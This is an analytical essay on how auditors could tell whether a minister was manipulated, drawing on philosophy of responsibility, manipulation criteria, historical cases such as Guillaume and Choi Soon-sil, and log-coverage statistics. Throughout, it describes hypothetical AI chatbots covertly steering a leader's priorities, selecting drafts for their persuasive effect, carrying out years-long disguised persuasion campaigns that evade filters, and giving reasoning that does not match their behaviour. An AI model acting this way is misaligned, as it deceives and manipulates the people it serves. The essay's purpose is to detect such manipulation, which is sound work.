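Harry Frankfurt would have rejected the argument's second step, at least as a claim about responsibility. On his view, a person is responsible for acting on a desire if she is wholeheartedly behind it and it fits well enough with the rest of her psychology, whatever caused it. In a passage that McKenna quotes, he wrote that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". He accepted that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, and thought she would then be responsible for what she did. He reasoned that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, whether or not anyone arranged them.

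The dispute is about whether responsibility depends on how a person came to be the way she is. It might, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, however it looks. Or responsibility might be like size, which two objects share if they measure the same, whatever their histories. McKenna does not take a side, but argues that defenders of the historical view have not refuted Frankfurt's. Wenzel, in *Manipulated Agents*, suggests that Frankfurt could say a manipulated person doesn't really identify with her new values. That would preserve the common intuition about Beth, but only by making responsibility depend on history after all.

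If Frankfurt is right, auditors could judge the minister's responsibility without a log. They would ask her in July whether she had reservations about her new priorities, and check how well those priorities fitted her other commitments.

The log would still be useful. McKenna points out that every sensible theory has to give history some role. If one drunk driver chose to drink and another was force-fed two bottles of tequila, only the first is responsible for crashing. Similarly, if officials had warned the minister in February not to discuss policy with the chatbot on her phone, she would bear some responsibility for what followed.

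Frankfurt's view also leaves open whether the manipulator did wrong. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, considers a version in which brainwashers give Beth the values of the murderer Charles Manson. He argues that she would deserve blame for injuring people, because her actions would express real ill will. Someone could agree with him and still condemn the brainwashers. The dispute therefore affects what the public should think of the minister more than whether to keep a log, since on either view her government would want to know who rewrote the digest's instructions.

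### Criteria that auditors could apply

Auditors working from transcripts need criteria for identifying manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed existing definitions and identified four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It found no consensus on how to combine or measure them.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. For example, training that rewards users' approval may also reward manipulative ways of winning it. An incentive doesn't prove that the system acted on it. A system can also behave manipulatively without an incentive, because it may imitate manipulative writing in its training data.

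Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if its behaviour came from something like planning for an effect. One sign would be that the system adapts to keep its influence when circumstances change. Auditors could rerun the chatbot with a simulated minister who isn't moved by stories about crime. If it switched to arguments about cost and still steered each conversation to the border, planning would be a likely explanation. Auditors can't rerun the aide, and a log of his words doesn't record his motives. Some philosophers wouldn't require proof that he meant to manipulate the minister, because they think it is enough that he had an aim and was reckless about how he achieved it.

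Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not accept it. Ashton and Franklin (2022) disagree in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, holding that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. The example of a gambler who understands slot machines and keeps playing seems to support their view.

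Harm is the most contested element. If auditors compare the minister with how she was in January, any large change, including learning, looks like damage. They could instead estimate how she would have changed without the chatbot, but then they must decide what she would have read in its place. Checking facts doesn't settle the matter, because people can manipulate others with true statements, for example by listing real recent crashes to keep a friend off a plane.

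Another approach is to ask what kinds of change the person wants. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences) from preference-change preferences (preferences about how those preferences form). Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them, and would presumably be grateful to a system that changed this. A leader's office could ask her every January which kinds of persuasion she accepts and refuses.

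Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. A plausible test of legitimacy is how much the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Someone who suspects she is missing something, goes to concerts and gradually comes to love jazz easily passes this test. Someone whom a cult drugs and pressures into loving jazz fails it. Someone who comes to love jazz because a video site kept recommending it falls somewhere in between, as does the minister with her digest.

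| Criterion | Log entries that bear on it | What no exposure log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | The model's version and operator | How the company trained the model |
| Intent | The system prompt, and saved inputs for rerunning the model | The model's internal planning; an adviser's motives |
| Covertness | Labels and disclosures that she saw, and instructions that she did not | What she understood about them |
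| Harm | The evidence and options that the influence left out | What she would have come to want otherwise |
| Her preferences about change | Statements she made before the shift | Preferences she never stated |
| Self-direction | Who began each conversation; her requests to change the digest, and the results | Whether she felt able to stop |

### The same paragraph from two sources

Suppose an honest aide gives the minister a paragraph about three border towns where crime has risen. Now suppose an AI system instead writes 500 drafts, predicts how far each would sway her towards the border, and gives her the one with the largest predicted effect. That draft matches the aide's paragraph word for word, and every statement in it is true. Since both paragraphs have the same effect on her, it may seem that if one is harmless, the other must be too.

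But the two paragraphs are not equally good evidence. Suppose there are 40 border towns, and the minister thinks it equally likely that crime has risen in 20 of them or in 36. The aide picked three towns at random. The chance that crime had risen in all three is:

- if it rose in 20 towns: (20 × 19 × 18) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 12%
- if it rose in 36 towns: (36 × 35 × 34) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 72%

After reading the aide's paragraph, she should be 86% confident that crime has risen in 36 towns, since 72 / (72 + 12) ≈ 0.86. The AI system could have found three such towns in either case, so its paragraph should leave her at 50%. If she mistakes the system's paragraph for an ordinary briefing, she will become much more confident without learning anything about how common the problem is. The paragraph is misleading because she doesn't know how the system chose it.

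To detect this, auditors need the rejected drafts, their scores and the aim behind the scoring. If the system scored drafts for clarity and accuracy, it was doing what a careful editor does. If it scored them by how much they would sway her, and nobody told her, the auditors have good evidence of manipulation.

They could sometimes work out the aim even if the operator had kept only the drafts and scores. Suppose 240 of the 500 drafts mentioned a town where crime had fallen, but none of the ten highest-scoring drafts did. If the scores were unrelated to whether a draft mentioned such a town, this would happen about 0.1% of the time.

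Rejected drafts won't always exist. An experienced aide tries out phrases in his head and uses the one he expects to work, so a log won't contain the others. An AI model may have learned during training which phrases persuade people, and so could write a persuasive paragraph on its first attempt. The closest equivalent to rejected drafts would then be in the training records of the company that trained the model, which a leader's office is unlikely to have.

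AI safety researchers have discussed a harder version of this problem. An attacker tells his AI assistant to talk to someone in his name, for years if necessary, until she adopts a particular moral theory and spreads it to her friends. The assistant must also avoid setting off her filters. Every message reads like normal conversation about how people should live. Any mistake in the argument is a philosophical one that neither she nor her own AI system can detect.

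Even a defender who can predict each message's effect as well as the attacker can doesn't see the messages the attacker rejected. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a message is persuasive because the attacker selected it for effect or because it is right. The defender might eventually notice that the mistakes keep pushing in one direction, but this would not settle the question. Suppose 31 of 40 messages favour the theory. An even-handed correspondent, who would favour it half the time, would send at least that many in only about one in 3,000 such conversations, so this one is probably an advocate. However, a sincere believer would produce the same pattern.

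The minister's late-night conversations about what a state owes its citizens were of this kind. The auditors may have to report that they know what changed her mind but cannot tell whether it was manipulation.

### Asking the leader whether she still agrees

The auditors could show the minister the history of her shift and ask whether she still stands by it. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar check for recommender systems, asking users after a change whether they approve of it. Christman came to favour a similar test. As Weimer describes it, a value is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained reflection on how it arose.

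The difficulty is that the minister may use the altered values to answer. Weimer notes that a manipulator could make an implanted value so central to someone's identity that she judges the rest of her life by it and rarely questions the value itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the same problem for theories based on reflection. A manipulated person's judgments about herself may be as tainted as her other decisions, and testing them by further reflection raises the same question again. If the minister were told that the chatbot kept mentioning a crime that frightened her, she might say she was grateful that something had finally woken her up. She might say this whether she had been manipulated or had learned something important.

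The test is therefore more informative when the leader rejects the change. As an invented example, suppose auditors show their histories to 100 manipulated leaders and 100 others, and 40 of the first group and 5 of the second disown their new priorities. The chance that a leader was manipulated rises from 50% to 89% (40 out of 45) if she disowns the change, but falls only to 39% (60 out of 155) if she endorses it.

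The test could also influence her answer. Auditors choose which entries to show her, and if they choose ones that look sinister, she might abandon a conclusion she had reached honestly. Asking her to defend the change might instead strengthen her belief in it, as happened in the Swedish experiments on false political answers. She may also find it hard to judge her own development. Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that accounts of autonomy based on reflection appear to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

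In a better version, auditors would not tell her what the advice was about. Before showing her the entries, they could ask whether she would accept advice from a system that chose among 500 drafts based on their effect on her. Her new view of the border would then influence her answer less, although she might guess why they were asking.

### Earlier commitments and outside judges

What the minister said in January could be a more independent standard because she said it before the shift. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin warn that a system could target meta-preferences first and then change the person's other preferences with their apparent consent.

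It is also unclear why the earlier values should take priority. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* raises this puzzle about someone who is deciding whether to have a child and expects parenthood to change what she values. If she always deferred to her present values, she might never make a change that she would later be glad of.

Deferring to earlier values could also block moral progress. A British politician who opposed votes for women in 1900 could have written down his commitment to an all-male electorate, and ten years later that commitment would have counted against the arguments that changed his mind. Limiting such commitments to how he could be persuaded would only partly solve this. He might have promised never to be swayed by emotional appeals, even though he needed to hear a suffragette's account of force-feeding in prison.

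A trusted outsider, such as an old colleague, could judge the change instead. So could an AI model that had learned the minister's views in January and flagged unexpected departures from them. But the outsider would have their own values and might have been talking to the same chatbot. An automated judge could discourage people from changing their minds. If an official's AI assistant warned him that an unusual argument would make him look compromised, he might keep it to himself. Officials' beliefs would then depend partly on which opinions the software flagged. Mistakes in the software could be hard to correct, because anyone who argued for changing it would look like an attacker. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* also counts preventing legitimate value change as a failure.

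Earlier commitments are therefore better grounds for delaying a decision than for forbidding it. If the minister's shift broke a commitment she had made in January, the government could postpone the transfer of funds for three months. Meanwhile, she would stop using the suspect chatbot, and someone would put the case for hospitals to her. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of a single AI conversation fades within months, so some manipulated shifts would weaken during the delay. A well-founded change of mind would usually survive it, but so would a shift caused by manipulation that had permanently changed her values. The delay could also do harm if the border really needed the money.

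## Influence that never enters the log

The auditors could judge the minister's late-night conversations only because she handed them over. Another minister might have refused, or forgotten them by July. Some influence is even harder to find, because a log can contain every word a leader heard and still omit what influenced them. The gaps fall into four kinds.

| Kind of gap | What the log may contain | What it lacks | How the gap may come to light |
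|---|---|---|---|
| Private contact | Nothing | The whole exchange | A witness, or the other person's records |
| Adviser with hidden ties or no post | The adviser's memos and meetings, or nothing | Whom the adviser works for, or that the leader has such an adviser | Personnel files, or official papers that turn up outside the office |
| Aide whom somebody else persuaded | The aide's advice | What changed the aide's mind | A change in the aide's memos over time |
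| Bias inside an AI system | Every question and answer | Why the answers lean one way | A comparison of many answers |

### Private contacts

In June 2010 the New York Times reported that White House officials were meeting lobbyists at a Caribou Coffee on Pennsylvania Avenue and other coffee shops nearby. According to a passage that the Washington Examiner reproduced, they had met hundreds of times in 18 months and had discussed Wall Street regulation, health care, federal stimulus money and climate policy. The Obama administration was then publishing the White House visitor logs to show how open it was. These meetings did not appear in the logs because the lobbyists had not entered the White House.

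Hendler (2010), in *The Coffee Lobby*, blamed the design of the White House visitor logs. The Secret Service kept them to record who came and went, so they covered only the White House, while officials also did business elsewhere. An exposure log that covers only a leader's office and official devices would have the same fault. The coffee-shop meetings were also with Obama's staff, not Obama himself. Even a perfect record of what reached him would have shown which arguments came from lobbyists only if his staff had named their sources.

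A private contact may also be an AI system. Americans with security clearances have to report close relationships with foreigners, but the rule covers only people. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. One participant endorsed a comment that AI can stand in for foreign contacts whom officials would otherwise have to disclose, but gave no example of anyone exploiting this gap. An official might not even know whose arguments a chatbot was repeating.

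### Advisers with hidden ties or no post

Günter Guillaume worked in the office of Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, while spying for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. In the historian Muenkel's account, the Stasi sent Guillaume to Frankfurt with his wife in 1956. He joined Brandt's Social Democratic Party the next year and rose through its local organisation. In 1970 the chancellery hired him to deal with trade unions, and after the 1972 election he became its aide for party matters. Police arrested him in April 1974. Brandt, who had many other troubles by then, resigned within two weeks.

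The Stasi did not originally send Guillaume to spy on Brandt. Brandt's foreign minister, Walter Scheel, said in an interview published by German History in Documents and Images that Guillaume had ended up at the chancellor's side "rather by chance", since nobody in 1956 expected Brandt to become chancellor.

An exposure log would have recorded Guillaume's memos and meetings under his own name, but not his employer in East Berlin. The warning signs were in his personnel file, as an official commission detailed in the Bundestag's *Bericht, den die Kommission „Vorbeugender Geheimschutz" über die Prüfung von Sicherheitsfragen*. The chancellery promised Guillaume the job in November 1969, before checking his background. In December its staff council refused to consent because he lacked the qualifications and the council suspected political favouritism. The security check then also raised concerns.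 Muenkel adds that the head of the chancellery dismissed warnings from the domestic intelligence service.

The case is weak evidence that a planted adviser can change a leader's priorities. Brandt found Guillaume servile and irritating, and in 1973 wanted to move him elsewhere. Muenkel documents a modest flow of information the other way, from Brandt's circle to East Berlin. The Stasi graded 19 of Guillaume's reports, rating 14 as having medium value, five as valuable and none as very valuable. He was probably most useful as a quiet listener when Brandt talked in small groups. A listener like that could tell a foreign service what persuades a leader, and a stolen exposure log is dangerous for the same reason.

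Choi Soon-sil apparently had far more influence, though she held no post. She had been a friend of the South Korean president, Park Geun-hye, for 40 years. Park's accusers said Park let Choi edit speeches, install appointees and secretly make policy decisions, according to Michigan Public's *South Korean Judges Uphold President Park Geun-hye's Impeachment* (2017). Verfassungsblog (2017), a legal commentary site, went further and wrote that Park could not make important decisions without Choi's approval or direction.

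The relationship was exposed in October 2016, when the television station JTBC reported that it had found Park's speeches and policy drafts on a discarded tablet that Choi had apparently owned, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *South Koreans demonstrate for President Park Guen-hye's resignation (Candlelight Revolution), 2016-2017*. The day after the news broke, Park admitted that she had shown Choi drafts of speeches during her first months in office. The Constitutional Court removed Park in March 2017. It found that Park had an adviser pass many official documents to Choi, and that she concealed and denied Choi's interference, according to the Associated Press' *A look at Constitutional Court ruling on S.Korea's leader*.

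Park's office could not have logged Choi's advice if Park was determined to hide it, but staff could have noticed its effects. Suppose an office keeps every draft of a speech and records who changed it. If drafts keep coming back from the president with new paragraphs in somebody else's style, she may have an adviser who isn't in the log. Presidents also rewrite their own speeches, so auditors would need many examples before concluding that.

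### Aides who have changed their minds

Suppose the minister's new aide has no hidden employer, but in January the chatbot he uses to prepare for meetings persuaded him that the border matters more than hospitals. He now gives the minister his sincere advice every week. The log lists him as the source, and he would pass any background check.

A participant in the study by Saeri and colleagues warned that people one trusts may "have their minds changed by AI without your knowing". This is again one expert's warning. In the case of the intelligence report about a Chinese ship, a chatbot's mistake did reach the military through an author who had trusted it. Officials caught that mistake, but a change in somebody's priorities is harder to catch because, unlike a claim about a ship's cargo, it can't be checked against the facts.

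The problem is worse if several aides rely on the same system. Suppose the minister has no idea whether a new border post would reduce smuggling, and asks five aides who are each right 70% of the time. If all five reach the same answer independently, she can be about 99% confident in it. If all five passed on the answer of one chatbot that is right 70% of the time, she should be only 70% confident. In either case, the log would list five conversations with five people.

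An office could close this gap by logging its aides' exposures as well, but the log would grow quickly. At 150 exposures each, a leader and ten aides would produce 1,650 entries a day. Adding ten people who advise each aide would bring the total to 16,650, and many of those people would not work for the government. Comparing each aide's memos over time would take less work. If an aide wrote mostly about hospitals until January and mostly about the border afterwards, auditors should look into what caused the change.

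### Bias inside an AI system

A chatbot's sources or training data can bias its answers in ways that no single answer reveals. When AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked video about a Senate candidate in Texas, a log could have recorded the answers and perhaps the pages they drew on, but it would not have identified who made the video. Bias from training is harder to trace because there may be no source page to find.

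Large biases are easy to notice without an audit, as when Grok praised Hitler. A slight preference for one reasonable option over another is much harder to spot, and people may still follow it, as the causal-inference practitioners usually followed their AI agent.

Auditors can find a slight preference only by looking at many answers together. Suppose the minister asks questions on which a neutral adviser would favour the border half the time, and her chatbot favours it 60% of the time. After 20 questions, the chatbot has favoured the border 12 times. A neutral adviser would favour it at least that often about 25% of the time, so the auditors have learned little. After 200 questions, the count is 120, which a neutral adviser would reach only about 0.3% of the time.

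The calculation assumes that the auditors know what a neutral adviser would say. On most political questions they don't, so they would have to compare the AI adviser with other AI systems. That would reveal a bias specific to one system, but not a bias that all of them had learned from similar training data.

Saving the chatbot's written reasoning would help less than it seems. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match its behaviour.

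### Whether logging moves influence elsewhere

A log could lose coverage if people respond by avoiding it, and the coffee-shop meetings are good evidence that they do. According to Hendler's account of the New York Times story, officials acknowledged that they sometimes met lobbyists there to keep the meetings off the record.

The logs were probably not the only reason for meeting outside the White House. A former aide to George W. Bush wrote in the Hudson Institute's *Obama's Semi-Opaque Transparency* that such meetings were nothing new and that he had often met friends at a Starbucks near the White House. He was unlikely to be avoiding a published record, since the Bush administration had resisted releasing its visitor logs, although meeting friends is different from meeting lobbyists. Time reported that when the press secretary, Jay Carney, was asked about meetings outside the White House,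 he said staff sometimes used a conference centre in nearby Jackson Place because the White House had few meeting rooms.

The evidence on private messaging is similarly mixed. By 2025 some of the most senior officials in the US government were using the messaging app Signal for official business. E Pluribus Unum's *U.S. National Archives reminds all officials that public records on Signal must* reproduces an April 2025 memo in which the National Archives warned agencies that automatic deletion could destroy federal records. Marco Rubio, then the acting head of the National Archives, had himself been in a Signal chat whose messages the national security adviser had set to delete. This shows that official business was at risk of going unrecorded, but not that record-keeping rules had led officials to use Signal. They may have used it because it is convenient and its encryption protects messages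 from eavesdroppers.

Vaughan Gething's motive is clearer, since he told colleagues he was deleting the group's messages because of freedom of information law. Dissenting votes at the Federal Reserve nearly disappeared after it agreed to publish transcripts, which also fits the idea that people take their disagreements elsewhere. Recording therefore seems likely to push some discussion off the record, but none of this evidence shows how much.

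A government could measure how many meetings logging drives out of ministers' offices by starting logs in half its departments a year before the rest. Suppose that in the departments with logs, meetings in ministers' offices fell from 100 to 80 a month, while the ministers' meetings elsewhere, according to their drivers' records, rose from 20 to 35. If neither figure changed in the other departments, about 15 of the 20 missing meetings had probably moved. The other five had either stopped or moved somewhere that no driver recorded.

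A log can still be useful if it pushes adversaries onto unlogged routes, because those routes may be slower or riskier for them. The AI systems that beat skilled debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues seem to have done so mainly by writing more, and faster. An AI system that can reach a leader only through what an aide remembers to tell her may lose much of that advantage. An adversary who uses a person also has to find that person, keep them loyal and accept that they may be caught.

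This reply is more convincing for a company or campaign group looking for easy influence than for an intelligence service, which can wait. Guillaume had lived in West Germany for nearly 14 years before he started at the chancellery. A log might therefore deter amateurs while the most capable adversaries keep using channels that auditors cannot see. It would still be worth having, but auditors could make a serious mistake by treating an innocent-looking log as proof that nobody had influenced the leader improperly.

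### Estimating what the log missed

An office can estimate its log's coverage by comparing the log with a separately kept record. Suppose the log lists 120 of the minister's contacts in a month, a private secretary's diary lists 80, and auditors comparing names and dates find 60 contacts in both.

The diary caught 60 of the log's 120 contacts, or half. If it also caught half of all the others, its 80 entries are half of the real total, which must be about 160:

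total ≈ (120 × 80) / 60 = 160

| | In the diary | Not in the diary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Not in the log | 20 | 20 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 80 | 160 |

The two records together list 140 different contacts, so about 20 of the estimated 160 are in neither. The log covers 120 of the 160, or 75%. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Luck affects the result, and with these numbers the real total could easily be anywhere from about 146 to 174.

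The estimate also depends on the two records being independent, which they often won't be. A formal meeting is likely to appear in both, and a chat at a party in neither. Suppose the minister really had 100 formal and 100 informal contacts, and both records are more likely to include the formal ones.

| | Real total | In the log | In the diary | In both | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal contacts | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 | 4 |
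| Informal contacts | 100 | 30 | 20 | 6 | 56 |
| All contacts | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 60 |

The auditors would see the same 120, 80 and 60 as before and again estimate a total of 160. But the real total is 200, and 60 contacts are missing from both records instead of 20. They can correct this by estimating each type separately. For formal contacts, (90 × 60) / 54 gives 100, and for informal ones, (30 × 20) / 6 also gives 100. The second figure is much less certain because it is based on only six matches.

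The method can measure how much an office forgets to write down, but even separate estimates can't detect contacts that someone deliberately keeps out of both records. If an adversary had 50 further contacts with the minister and none entered the log or the diary, the auditors would still count 120, 80 and 60, and their estimate would stay the same while the real total rose by 50.

People forget to log visits often enough that the omissions are worth measuring. Bob Dylan and Joan Baez attended a White House concert in February 2010, and the White House posted a video of Dylan's performance. Neither singer is in the visitor logs, according to the Center for Public Integrity, which found the logs similarly incomplete for thousands of other visitors. Anyone could discover that Dylan was missing, because nobody had tried to conceal his visit.

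### When the log contains no cause

Suppose the auditors review all the minister's logged exposures and find nothing that could explain her new priorities. People often change their minds for reasons that no log would contain, so the auditors can't conclude from this that somebody hid a channel. The minister may have thought about the border on a long walk, or talked about it with her husband.

Suppose, as before, that someone engineered 2% of shifts. Suppose also that auditors find no logged cause for 60% of engineered shifts and 50% of ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 shifts:

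| | No logged cause | Logged cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not engineered | 490 | 490 | 980 |
| Total | 502 | 498 | 1,000 |

Of the 502 shifts with no logged cause, 12 are engineered, so finding no logged cause raises the probability that a shift was engineered only from 2% to about 2.4%. Finding a logged cause helps the auditors just as little, since it lowers the probability only to 1.6%.

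Even if the adversaries were better at hiding, the probability that a shift with no logged cause was engineered would barely change. If no engineered shift had a logged cause, it would be 20 out of 510, or 3.9%. The probability depends mainly on how often ordinary shifts lack a logged cause. If only 5% of them did, it would be about 20%. But an office could get close to 5% only by recording the minister's family conversations and private thoughts, which would be far too intrusive.

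Auditors may also be slow to admit that they have found no cause. With 90 relevant exposures in 60 days, they will usually find something that could have changed her mind. If an unlogged conversation was the cause, they may blame the March briefing paper because it was the best candidate in the log. Their report should list the channels they could not examine and keep "cause not in the log" as a possible answer throughout.

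A particular fact with no source in the log is much stronger evidence of a gap than the lack of a logged cause for the overall shift. If the minister quoted an unpublished smuggling figure in April and no logged item contained it, she must have heard it through an unlogged channel. The auditors could ask her where it came from. She may have had an innocent conversation with a border guard, so the figure would show only that the log had a gap.

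### Partial remedies

To capture the coffee-shop meetings, Hendler proposed making either the lobbyist or the official report every contact, wherever it took place, as lobbyists for foreign governments already had to do. A government could ask both sides to report, so auditors could compare the two lists. Deciding which contacts count is difficult. Lee Drutman, writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, asked whether disclosure should extend to every phone call, or to a child's soccer game where a lobbyist's child was also playing.

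A rule based on job titles would miss important people. Andrew McLaughlin had been Google's head of global public policy before he became a technology official in the Obama White House, but he had never been a registered lobbyist. According to the Washington Examiner, emails that a consumer group obtained through a freedom of information request showed him regularly discussing policy with former colleagues at Google. A better rule would require leaders to report any substantial conversation about a decision they are about to make, whoever the other person is. That would cover Choi as well as lobbyists, though her conversations with Park would have been recorded only if Park had been willing to report them.

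Rotating advisers limits how long any one of them can influence a leader. It also lets auditors check whether the leader's views moved back after an adviser left. But it wastes experience, and each vacancy is an opportunity to place somebody new. Guillaume changed jobs after the 1972 election, and the move brought him closer to Brandt. Rotation would not have affected Choi, who held no official post.

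Aides could also keep their own logs of whom the leader mentions meeting and what she seems to have learned. An aide who travels with the minister may hear about a dinner that never appeared in her official diary. These notes could serve as the second record in a coverage estimate if the aide has not copied them from the first. The risk is that the office gives the job to someone like Guillaume. Two aides who cannot see each other's notes would be safer than one, though many leaders would dislike having staff write down their casual remarks.

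Consulting several independent AI systems can protect a leader against a bias in one of them. Suppose each of three systems has a 20% chance of leaving out a policy's cost to hospitals. If their omissions are independent, all three will leave it out only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each system's omissions come from a gap in training data that all three share, all three will leave it out about 10% of the time, and their agreement may make the leader more confident. The leader's office should choose systems from different companies that draw on different sources, and occasionally ask a person who uses none of them.

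Cutting the leader off from all outside contact would be the most complete remedy, but the AI safety researchers who considered this thought it would greatly harm a person's moral development. People correct their values partly by meeting others who see things differently. If the minister had been wrong to neglect the border in January, she might have found out only by talking to people who lived there.

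Isolation would also give great influence to whoever still had access to the leader. Park's critics called her aloof, and her own officials had no authority to question the adviser she is said to have depended on.
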